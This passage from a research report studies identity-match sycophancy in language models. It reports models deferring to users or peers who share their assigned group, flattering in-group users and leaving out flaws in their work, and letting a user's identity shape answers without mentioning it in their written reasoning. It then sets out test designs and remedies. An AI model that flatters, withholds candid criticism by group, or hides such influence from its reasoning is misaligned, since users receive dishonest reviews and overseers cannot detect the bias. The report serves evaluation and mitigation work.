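The effect of email addresses is harder to explain by company loyalty. Claude was 11 points less suspicious when Askell's request came with an address she had published, but only 3.3 points less when it came with an invented Anthropic address. If Claude were responding to a shared company, the Anthropic address should have had the larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because the note in the model's context named her employer both times.

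The user's employer did matter somewhat. People with ordinary names at AI organisations shifted Claude's confidence and grades in the same direction as their famous colleagues, but by less. Some of the extra trust may have been sensible rather than deferential, since a request for help with a convincing hoax is less worrying from someone whose job involves studying AI safety.

On balance, the results fit models reacting to information they have about particular people better than they fit loyalty to a group. A crossed design could test this directly by giving Claude and GPT models the same borderline requests from equally well-known Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, and using M to measure whether each model trusted its own company's staff more.

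*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that some models could identify certain authors from a single piece of writing, so a user may be recognised without giving a name. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with high confidence in less than half a percent of their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time, although its average stated confidence was 43%. A model this overconfident could favour a user because of an identity the user doesn't have.

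### Effects that don't appear in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn why a model behaved as it did. Zhong and colleagues had another model search Claude's reasoning for any mention of the user's identity. They concentrated on the names with the most extreme effects, where mentions should have been most likely. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

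Only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning were available, and they may have left out some mentions. But when Zhong and colleagues turned reasoning off, Askell's name still lowered Claude's confidence by about 5 points, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on anything the model writes in its reasoning.

Among older models, GLM-4.6's reasoning mentioned the user 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5's did so 30% of the time. The rate was below 2% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although their behaviour still changed with the user's identity. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a newer model, was an exception at 63%.

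The effect of a job description depended more on reasoning than the effect of a famous name did. When the note said that an unknown user tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, and it discussed who the user was in a quarter of its replies to some of these users. Turning reasoning off reduced the drop to 1.7 points. The average drop for well-known people in AI remained at least 80% as large without reasoning.

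If the same holds for groups, a conservative persona's favouritism might be easier to spot in its reasoning when the user says "I'm a conservative" than when the model infers it. In either case, reasoning that never mentions the user's politics would be weak evidence that they had no influence. Cohen's students likewise attributed their opinions to a policy's details when the party label had most of the influence.

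### Chat apps and developer interfaces

Researchers usually test models through the interfaces that companies provide for developers, while most people use an app or website. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the two by sending the same Reddit posts through both and collecting 57,000 responses. They measured whether a model validated the user, softened its criticism, accepted the user's framing, or sided with both parties to the same conflict when each asked separately. With the four measures pooled, the rates of sycophancy were:

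| | Chat app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek's reversal came from the last measure. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43.0% of conflicts in the app and 82.3% through the developer interface. Apps can add instructions, safety filters and memory, but the experiment couldn't show which of these caused the differences. Every prompt began a new conversation, and Klem and Peters did not vary the user's identity.

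If an app raised deference equally for every pairing, the increase would cancel out of M. But if it pushed deference above 80%, a match effect found through a developer interface could shrink because deference would have little room to rise. An app's hidden instructions could also weaken a persona by telling the model that it is the company's assistant. If the app stores the user's politics in its memory, that memory could reveal a match that a test without memory would miss.

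## How to test a model for the effect

A researcher can measure M, the extra deference from the pairing of persona and user, with a few thousand short conversations. The hard part is writing material that favors neither group. The procedure below uses conservative and liberal identities, but any two contrasting groups would work.

### Choosing and wording the identities

The researcher needs two personas, two kinds of user and a version of each with no identity. Combining them gives nine conditions:

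| | Conservative user | Liberal user | No user identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative persona** | Matched | Mismatched | Persona alone |
| **Liberal persona** | Mismatched | Matched | Persona alone |
| **No persona** | User identity alone | User identity alone | Baseline |

The matched and mismatched conditions give M, and the other five conditions help explain it. Repeating the design with Group Blue and Group Green adds only eight conditions, because both designs can share a baseline.

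Even the baseline may reveal the user's identity. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models infer users' demographic traits from the wording of a question alone. The researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to describe the likely author of each message. Adding a version with labels unrelated to any group also helps, such as "You are at desk 14" for the model and "I'm at desk 9" for the user. If those labels change deference, part of any difference from the baseline comes from having a label at all.

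Each identity needs several wordings, perhaps ten, which the researcher assigns at random. With only one wording, a result might depend on that phrase. Matched conversations would also contain the word "conservative" twice and mismatched ones only once, and the model might respond to the repetition. Pairing "You are a conservative" with "I'm on the right politically" avoids the repetition.

Each prompt should state each identity only once. In Lee's experiment with agents in groups called Kappa and Tilon, the prompt could mention group labels up to 21 times per turn. When the labels appeared only twice, once for each party, between 34% and 80% of the original bias remained, depending on the model. A test that repeats the labels could overstate the effect in ordinary use.

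### Three tasks

Measuring **agreement** requires questions with known answers. The user proposes a wrong answer without giving reasons, and the researcher records whether the model adopts it. Beforehand, the researcher should ask each question several times under each persona, with no suggestion from the user, and keep only the questions the model reliably answers correctly under both. Filtering separately for each persona could leave the conditions with different questions, because a persona can change what a model gets right.

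Testing **candour** requires drafts with planted flaws. The argument about school hours already has three: it draws on only one school, covers only one term and makes no comparison with other schools. The score is the share of planted flaws that the model's review omits. A second score can record whether the review treats each flaw it mentions as serious or minor, because a model can mention a fatal flaw but understate it.

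Testing whether a model **holds its position** requires a user who objects repeatedly without offering a new argument. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* used conversations in which a model had written the user's first message and the assistant's first answer in advance, followed by one of ten stock objections chosen at random. The assistant had therefore always taken a position before the user objected. A test for the match effect could adapt this method by using three objections in a row and recording when the model gives way. Some trials should use the model's own first answer, since it may defend that answer differently from one written for it.

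The user's words must be identical in every condition except for the statement of identity.

### Trials where the user is right

If the user is always wrong, a model that ignores everything an out-group user says will look independent. These invented results show why the researcher also needs trials where the user is right:

| | Gives way when the user is wrong | Accepts a correction when the user is right |
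|---|---|---|
| In-group user | 40% | 80% |
| Out-group user, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Out-group user, second model | 20% | 60% |

Both models defer to a mistaken in-group user 20 percentage points more often than to a mistaken out-group user. The first model is better at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones when the user belongs to the out-group. The second defers less to out-group users whether they are right or wrong, so it also rejects more of their correct claims.

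Agreeing with the user should be correct in about half of all trials, and the researcher should report these trials separately. To create them, the researcher can write a wrong first answer for the model and have the user object with the right one. In the review task, some drafts should be sound, so that a model that invents faults in out-group work doesn't get credit for candour.

The same check matters when comparing ways of running the model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites research in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong consensus but also less likely to accept a correct one.

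### Hiding identities from the judges

A program can score multiple-choice answers, but reviews and replies to objections need a human or model judge. A judge who knows the user is conservative may read the same sentence differently. Fu and colleagues showed their judges only the news event and the model's answer, and they told the models being tested not to mention the user's group.

That instruction could make a model more cautious about identity than usual. Deleting any mention of the user's group afterwards avoids this, although other clues may remain. Either way, the researcher can ask the judges to guess which condition each answer came from. If they do better than chance, they are not fully blind. People should also score a sample of the answers to check the model judges.

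A test should count refusals separately, because if a model refused mostly out-group users, leaving those cases out would hide part of the difference in treatment. Fu and colleagues left political refusals out of their average scores. This made little difference for most models because they refused less than 0.5% of the time, but Mistral Small 3.2 refused in 4–5% of trials when it had a persona.

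### Ruling out other explanations

The model may hold a **stereotype about the user**, such as that conservatives know more about business. If it holds this stereotype under every persona, its effect cancels out of M, and the conditions without a persona show the size of that effect. The drafts should also be equally plausible from either group. The researcher can ask people to guess the politics of each draft's author and drop any draft that most of them assign to one side. If M is about the same for Blue and Green as for conservatives and liberals, political stereotypes are unlikely to be the main cause.

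A **persona that is agreeable to everyone** also cancels out of M, but it may leave little room for deference to increase further. The conditions where the user has no identity reveal such a persona.

**Shared expertise** is harder to remove, because a nurse has good reason to trust another nurse on a medical question. The simplest control is to give every user and persona the same occupation and vary only their politics. Another is to vary qualifications separately from group membership. *LLMs Trust Their Own* did something similar by describing peers as "safety-aligned" or not. When the prompt didn't state the model's own status, conformity to wrong majorities rose from 13.3% to 19.6% if the peers had this credential and fell to 6.2% if they didn't. When the prompt did state the model's status, the model conformed more to peers who shared it, whether or not they were safety-aligned. Apparent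 credibility and shared membership therefore had separate effects.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a game that needs no expertise. The model is told that someone has chosen one of two urns, sees a coloured chip drawn from it, and then receives another participant's report about a second chip. Only the description of that participant changes. The design measures separately whether the model ignores the report and how much weight it gives a report it uses.

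Suppose one urn is 70% red chips and the other is 30% red, and each was equally likely to be chosen. After seeing a red chip, the model should give a 70% chance that the mostly red urn was chosen. If the participant then reports a blue chip, a model that ignores the report will stay at 70%, and one that trusts it completely will drop to 50%. An answer of 60% implies that the model treats the participant as right about 77% of the time. Comparing participants who share the persona's politics with participants who have the opposite politics would show how much a shared identity changes that figure.

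**Tone** can produce a false match effect if in-group users express enthusiasm and out-group users express dislike, as in the experiment on film tastes. Every user should state a group they belong to or something they like, without attacking the other side. For example, a test can contrast "I'm a conservative" with "I'm a liberal" rather than with "I can't stand conservatives".

An effect is hard to detect on items where the model almost always or almost never defers. The researcher should run a pilot without identities and choose items on which the model defers between about 30% and 70% of the time. The pilot answers should not be included in the final result, because some items will have fallen in that range by chance.

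### How many conversations the test needs

If the model defers about half the time, each measured rate has a variance of 0.25/n, where n is the number of independent trials per condition. M adds and subtracts four such rates and halves the result, so its variance is 4 × (0.25/n) / 4, or 0.25/n. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 0.5/√n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size. The number of trials per condition is therefore (2.8 × 0.5 / M)², which gives:

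| Size of M | Trials per condition | Trials in the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 784 |
| 5 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 3 points | 2,178 | 8,712 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |

These numbers apply to each outcome separately. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many trials, so an experiment with 100 trials per condition has little chance of detecting an effect of a few points.

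Using the same items in all four conditions reduces the number of conversations needed. Some questions make a model more likely to defer whoever is asking, which raises the deference rate in all four conditions. Calculating M for each item and then averaging cancels out this shared variation. When the outcomes for one item have a correlation of *r* between any two conditions, the variance of M falls to 0.25(1 − *r*)/n. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 5 points takes 392 items, or 1,568 conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models.

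Running the same item many times does not replace testing many items. Suppose a researcher runs 50 items 100 times each in every condition. Treating these as 5,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 0.7 points. But if M is 20 points on ten of the items and zero on the rest, the choice of items alone adds an error of about 1.1 points, which more runs of the same items cannot reduce. The total error is then about 1.3 points, nearly twice the 0.7 points first calculated.

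Different wordings of one question also count as a single item. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates the error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) carries out paired and grouped comparisons.

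Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce random variation. At that setting the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which can distort the result. If a model would defer to in-group users 52% of the time and out-group users 48% of the time, a temperature of zero could turn that 4-point gap into a 100-point one. For one-letter answers, it is better to record the probability the model gives each letter, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

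The researcher should choose one main outcome in advance or correct for the number of tests. Three outcomes and two pairs of identities give six values of M. If the true effect were always zero and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one value was significant at the 5% level.

### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect. With 784 independent trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a match effect of 3 points. Before starting, the researcher should decide the largest effect that would be unimportant. They should conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the whole interval falls within that limit.

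Two further checks show whether the test works. In a null test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses, the researcher compares two samples that should not differ. Here, both kinds of user could make the same statement about themselves, and M should then be close to zero. In a positive control, the researcher tells the model to go easier on users who share its identity. If the test can't detect this deliberate favouritism, it won't detect a subtler kind.

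### Bias that overall counts miss

Lee's experiment, cited in later work as *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*, shows why the results need to be broken down by pairing. The audit is a count of how often agents take each action. Lee compared these counts when the prompts hid the groups and when they showed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, no action's share changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Some other models changed more, but they mostly replaced one friendly or neutral action with another, and none criticised or gossiped more.

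The bias appeared when Lee sorted the actions by recipient. In a version that rationed cooperation, Llama complimented in-group members in 96.2% of turns and out-group members in 90.9%. In most of the remaining out-group turns, it gave a bland acknowledgement instead. In one pair of turns from Qwen3-8B, an agent described as "diplomatic and fair" greeted a member of the other group politely and then complimented a member of its own, although it had the same trust score for both.

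Lee also tracked these trust scores, which started at 0.5 and rose or fell with each action. After 500 turns, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. When the prompts hid the groups, the difference never exceeded 0.008 in either direction. The trust gap partly reflects the rules of the simulation, because compliments raised trust on both sides and agents saw their scores. The difference in who received each action is better evidence of how the models behaved.

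Comparing how each group fared overall could also have missed the bias, because Kappa agents favoured Kappa and Tilon agents favoured Tilon, and the two preferences could cancel out. A company that offers a conservative and a liberal chatbot might find that conservative and liberal users receive equally critical reviews on average, even if each chatbot is less critical of users who share its politics.

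Reading the agents' stated reasons would have caught only some cases. When the groups were visible, the agents named them in 6.9% to 30.5% of their reasons, depending on the model. These rates may not hold for models larger than those Lee tested.

### Reading deference from internal activity

A model's written reasoning often doesn't mention the user's identity, so researchers have also looked for signs of deference in the model's internal activity. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

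*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained probes to tell replies that gave way to an objection from replies that held firm. Some conversations concerned false claims and others concerned opinions. The table shows how well each probe worked, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
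| False claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | False claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Llama, a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy was much worse at detecting the other, so a researcher looking for a match effect may need a separate probe for each outcome. The probes' high scores are also less impressive because the probes used the model's activity at the end of the reply, when anyone reading the text could already tell whether the model had deferred to the user.

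*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning to estimate how strongly the model favoured the user's wrong answer over the right one. Such a measure could reveal an identity-match effect too small to change the final answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looked for signs of sycophancy in individual layers and components of a model, then altered the activity there to test whether it affected behaviour. The second step matters because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

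Internal activity could also show whether a model misses a flaw or detects it without mentioning it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same factual questions from users with 18 different identities. The accuracy of its answers varied with the identity, but probes of the model's factual knowledge were 86–87% accurate for every identity. If a conservative persona praised a conservative's argument about school hours while a probe still detected the flaw, the model would probably be withholding criticism. If the probe no longer detected the flaw, the model might be interpreting the argument more charitably, as Cohen proposed people do with their own party's policies.

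A probe's score means little without a comparison. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes measuring how much of the target a simple method can predict from the input alone, and crediting the probe only with what it adds. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one about users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. A model's direct guesses about users need a comparison too. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi scored 50.5 when it guessed people's age groups from real conversations, which was better than random guessing (33.3) but worse than always naming the most common group (52.8).

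To apply this to the match effect, a researcher could train a probe for deference on conversations with no identities, run it in all four matched and mismatched conditions, and calculate M from its scores. The researcher should then repeat these steps with a classifier given only the text. If M is the same, the probe has revealed nothing beyond what the text already shows. The researcher would also have to recheck the probe after every update to the model, since further training can reorganise the relevant connections, as *Localized, unstable, and entangled* found for "us and them" language.

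## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

A developer who finds a match effect can reword the prompt, make the model reason before it answers, hide identities from it, or train it differently. Researchers have tried the first three on agents that share an identity with a peer, but have tested the training methods only on sycophancy in general. Nobody appears to have tested any of the four on an assistant that shares an identity with its user.

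The aim is a model that mentions the same flaws whoever the user is and still accepts a correction when the user is right. Reducing M to zero does not guarantee this. If a model defers to in-group users 60% of the time and to out-group users 50% of the time, a developer could close the gap by raising the out-group rate to 60%, but out-group users would then get worse reviews.

### What developers' rules permit

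A system prompt that says only "You are a conservative" doesn't specify how the model should treat liberals. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says models should use judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend.

The revision gives some guidance on that judgment. As Mowshowitz describes it, what a model knows of a person's history should not override the details of the request. A request for an honest review is such a detail, whatever the user's politics. The revision also criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval" and says they should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences. Someone about to submit the argument about school hours would presumably want to know that it rests on one school and one term.

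These rules allow other differences between users. Users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, so someone who wants only encouragement on a first draft can presumably ask for it, whatever their politics. Under the Spec, models should work in what they know about a user silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation smoother, but it would also make a match effect harder for users to notice.

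Under Anthropic's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should think and behave, Claude should not flatter people or be sycophantic. Companies can give Claude a persona with a different name and personality, but they can't direct it to discriminate illegally against users. That limit may not cover the school example, because many anti-discrimination laws don't protect political opinions. A more relevant passage compares Claude's position on divisive subjects to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on every side.

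*LLMs Trust Their Own* notes that both companies' documents cover which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight to give another agent's answer when it conflicts with the model's own. There is therefore no published standard for how much a model should conform to other agents.

### Telling the model to ignore similarity

*Truth or Tribe* tested three prompts on GPT-4o, using exam questions from MMLU-Pro. It again measured the Tribe Coefficient, the extra influence of a similar peer's wrong answers.

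The simplest prompt added an identity-blind instruction to the agent's system prompt. The agent kept its persona but had to judge facts objectively and not let a shared background affect its view of a peer's accuracy. A reminder at the end of the prompt repeated the point.

In structured counterfactual reasoning, the agent gave a reason why each peer might be wrong, then a reason why each might be right, before choosing an answer. The remaining prompt added two imaginary advisers. The agent wrote what a neutral Logician would conclude and what a Skeptic would question, then weighed both against its own view and the peers' answers.

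All three prompts reduced the coefficient substantially. The identity-blind instruction worked best, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the advisers. The identity-blind instruction also needs only one reply, while each of the others needs three. The advisers may have helped least because the agent invented them, so they could easily share its biases.

This is the most direct evidence that any prompt reduces the effect, but it comes from one model and one set of questions. A lower coefficient doesn't show that the agent got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because an agent that ignored both peers would have a coefficient of zero. Since a similar peer in this experiment often seemed better qualified, the instruction may also have made the agent ignore useful information while reducing its bias.

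There is less reason for optimism in Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran a version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the average answer moved from the answer to that blind version:

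| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Remove them from the text, then answer | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The figures are differences in log-odds. A difference of 1.34 means that the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of nearly four.

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, though most reduced the average advantage of one group over another. A researcher who checked only group averages would therefore have called most of the instructions a partial success. A similar instruction could bring M close to zero while making individual reviews less reliable, with some too harsh and others too lenient.

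The two papers may disagree because they used different tasks. An exam question has a right answer that the agent can try to work out on its own when it disregards its peers. A loan decision has no such answer, so a model told to ignore part of the description has to estimate what it would have said without that part. Reviewing an argument falls in between, because the flaw in the school argument is a matter of logic, but how much it matters is a judgment.

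A prompt can also overcorrect. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and always included both sides' accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled as the user's. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both strongly favoured the user. When the user told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in their favour, it favoured the other party. Qwen still strongly favoured the user under every instruction. A conservative persona told not to go easy on fellow conservatives might likewise become harder on them than on liberals, which would make M negative.

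Some developers could avoid the problem by not assigning the model an identity. A company that wants a conservative perspective on tax can ask for that without telling the model that it is a conservative. The model would then have no assigned group in common with the user when it reviews, say, an argument about school hours. This seems worth trying first because it takes no extra work, though no experiment has compared the two wordings for this purpose.

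### Reasoning before answering

Most of the experiments with Blue and Green groups required a one-letter answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* repeated them with an instruction to explain the reasoning first, using the same 12 models and the same questions. When nobody had a group, conformity to a unanimous wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The gap between in-group and out-group majorities shrank even more:

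| Groups | Gap with a one-letter answer | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Model families | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| AI and human | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The average gap fell by nearly three-quarters, from 9.1 points to 2.4, while overall conformity halved, so lower conformity doesn't fully explain the smaller gap. Only the Blue and Green labels still made a statistically significant difference from the condition without groups, with conformity slightly higher for the in-group and slightly lower for the out-group.

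Reasoning also largely stopped correct objections from backfiring. Without reasoning, models followed their in-group's wrong answer more often when an out-group member gave the right one than when nobody objected. When models reasoned, the rates were nearly the same, at 8.0% with the objection and 8.1% without it. Group membership still helped in one case, when an in-group member who gave the right answer reduced conformity to a wrong out-group majority to 3.9%.

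This makes reasoning the best-supported remedy for conformity between agents, and many current chatbots already reason before they answer. It may do less to reduce deference to users. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites work in which reasoning increased sycophancy, perhaps because a model can use the extra text to argue for what the user believes. Reasoning also takes time and money, so companies often limit it or send simple requests to a model that skips it. A chatbot could then treat users less evenly on easy questions than on hard ones.

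### Why credentials are a poor substitute

Another approach is to tell the model which participants deserve trust, in the hope that it will stop relying on group membership. The safety labels in *LLMs Trust Their Own* had a large effect on conformity, but the group effects remained.

The labels also created a new weakness, because a single unverified sentence in the prompt about a credential was enough to make models reject a correct answer. When the model and a wrong majority both had the credential, the model conformed 23.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an in-group majority with an ordinary label. Conformity *rose* to 35.8% when one participant without the credential gave the right answer.

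For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a "verified teacher" label on a user's profile. If the company has checked this, it may be a good reason to trust the user's account of how school timetables work, but it is no reason to overlook a missing comparison with other schools. If the user added the label themselves, it gives them an easy way to get softer reviews.

### Resisting pressure and rejecting corrections

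*LLMs Trust Their Own* kept only questions the models had answered correctly without advice, so its main experiments can't show whether reasoning also makes models reject good advice. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested models with both good and bad advice. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers had no group labels, so the results concern conformity in general.

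Models that had been right abandoned their answer 62.9% of the time when all six peers were wrong, while models that had been wrong adopted the correct answer 51.5% of the time when all six were right. Qu and colleagues compared both rates with a condition where the peers disagreed, and found that wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points and right peers raised helpful ones by 18.8. Part of the difference is probably because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder.

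The models differed so much that these averages describe none of them well. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed a unanimous group, whether it was wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Gemma-2-9B abandoned a right answer only 18.4% of the time, but it also accepted a unanimous correction only 5.0% of the time, so the low first figure mostly reflects a tendency to keep its original answer rather than good judgment.

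Qu and colleagues then tried two remedies. Asking models to think step by step cut harmful changes under a unanimous wrong group from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also made models less likely to accept a right answer. Asking them to reconsider after seeing the peers had these effects:

| | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when all peers are wrong | 63.9% | 41.2% |
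| Adopts the right answer when all peers are right | 52.7% | 33.4% |

Reconsidering prevented 22.7 harmful changes per 100 opportunities, but it also prevented 19.3 helpful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the group. If either the model or the whole group is right in every disagreement, reconsidering improves the model's accuracy when the model was initially right in more than 19.3 / (19.3 + 22.7), or about 46%, of them. It would probably make a chatbot that corrects common misconceptions more accurate, but could easily make one that advises specialists about their own field less accurate.

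Step-by-step reasoning and reconsidering seem to fail for different reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's first explanation stays in the conversation, and the model tends to stick with it even if it was wrong. With reconsidering, the model mostly returns to its first answer, right or wrong. Neither remedy makes the model check the peers' answers against the question. Qu and colleagues recommend requiring evidence for or against each answer before the model changes its own, but they didn't test this.

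A remedy for the match effect might lower M simply by making the model stop changing its answers for anyone, since a model that never changes its answers can't favour users who match its persona. Users who were right would lose the most. A conservative persona would keep its mistake whether a conservative or a liberal correctly pointed it out.

### Hiding identities from the model

If a model can't reliably answer as if biasing details were absent from its prompt, a developer can get an answer from a copy that never receives them. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. They let a model send a prompt without those details to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer before replying.

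In the decisions about loans and promotions, both models mostly followed the blind copy's answer when it was based on a properly edited prompt. This brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other remedy did, and neither race nor gender still made a significant difference. In the disputes, where the blind version replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", sycophancy fell sharply but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that some of the sycophancy was knowing, because the model had received the unbiased answer and overruled it.

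Models did much worse when they had to arrange this themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy of itself in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, and both rarely did so in the disputes. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent after that instruction, and Qwen left them in 78%. Developers should therefore edit the prompts in advance instead of relying on the model to do it.

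For the school argument, this could work in two steps. A copy of the model with no persona receives only the argument and lists its flaws, so the user's politics can't affect the list. The developer then instructs the conservative persona to write the review in its own voice and include every flaw on the list. The persona could still obscure a flaw with praise, but the developer could catch omissions by comparing the review with the list. Nobody has tested this for a match effect, though it is close to the methods that worked for race, gender and siding with the user.

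The evidence for hiding identities is more direct in conversations between agents. *Truth or Tribe* found that the bias it measured nearly disappeared when the peers' personas were hidden. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization*, went further and removed the labels that let an agent tell its own earlier answer from a peer's, so it had to judge all the answers on the same terms. *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends having every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, so that group labels can't affect its first answer.

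Adding more diverse agents is not a substitute for hiding their identities. When *Truth or Tribe* gave GPT-4o four peers instead of two, wrong answers from similar peers still misled it more than wrong answers from dissimilar ones, even when only one of the four was similar.

Hiding a user's identity from the model works less well when the rest of the message reveals it. Deleting "I'm a conservative" does little if the next paragraph argues for a conservative tax policy in terms conservatives usually use. A model could first rewrite the argument in neutral language, but it might improve a weak argument or weaken a good one.

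### Training with and without the cue

Training could teach a model to treat users evenly without a developer's prompt. One method is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. The developer collects the model's answer to a prompt without the cue, then adds the cue and trains the model to give the original answer. The training targets are the model's own answers, so nobody has to write them.

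*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) applied consistency training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts in which the user suggested an answer. The training reduced this bias in the model's reasoning by 86% on new tasks. It also reduced other kinds of bias, which it had not covered, by an average of 37%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) found that the method also made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. The paper also tested a second method, which trains the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to match across prompts with and without the biasing cue. Neither study gave the model an identity that a user might share.

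Adapting the method to the match effect would need training pairs like this one:

| | Matched user | Unmatched user |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned identity | "You are a conservative." | "You are a conservative." |
| User's introduction | "I'm a conservative." | "I'm a liberal." |
| Request | An honest review of the school argument | The same |
| Model's review before training | Calls it persuasive and suggests a livelier opening | Says that one term at one school can't show what caused the rise |
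| Review to learn | Names the single school, the single term and the missing comparison | The same |

The training target is the review that the same conservative persona writes when the user has given no identity. Training raises the probability of that review for both the matched and the unmatched user. It changes the matched case most, because the model's current answer there is furthest from the target. The unmatched case is still needed because without it the model could simply learn to be harsher with conservatives.

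Before consistency training, the developer has to check the response to the anonymous user, which serves as the target. If the model with the conservative persona misses the flaw there too, training will teach it to miss the flaw for everybody. Training would also need the same pairs with a liberal persona, and many sound arguments, or the model might learn to list faults in every review.

A second method uses synthetic data in which a claim's truth is unrelated to who believes it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, took claims with known answers and attached an invented user's opinion to each at random. Brief training on these examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow users' opinions on new prompts. The researchers left out claims the model couldn't evaluate by itself, because training on those could only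 teach it to guess.

To cover shared identities, a developer could write 400 training examples, with 50 for each combination of conservative or liberal persona, conservative or liberal user, and true or false claim. Half the claims would be true whether or not the persona and user matched, so a match would not help predict whether a claim was true. A model that agreed more with matched users would therefore make more mistakes in training.

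Either method might work only for the kinds of group used in training. When researchers trained Qwen3-14B to agree selectively with users who shared its taste in fruit, the behavior did not carry over to film tastes or philosophical questions. Similarly, training a model to treat conservatives and liberals alike may not make it treat nurses and teachers alike, or fans of rival football teams. A developer would need to train on many kinds of group and hold others back to test whether the training generalized.

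### Weaker characters and less personal help

People who choose a chatbot with a strong character may not want it to be impartial. A club's chatbot that can't side with its own fans against a rival's isn't fulfilling its role. Training on replies from a model with no persona could weaken the character in every conversation, including those where nobody asked for a judgment. The identity-blind instruction is narrower because it keeps the persona and restricts only judgments of fact. *Truth or Tribe* didn't examine whether the personas remained convincing, so the instruction's effect on them is unknown.

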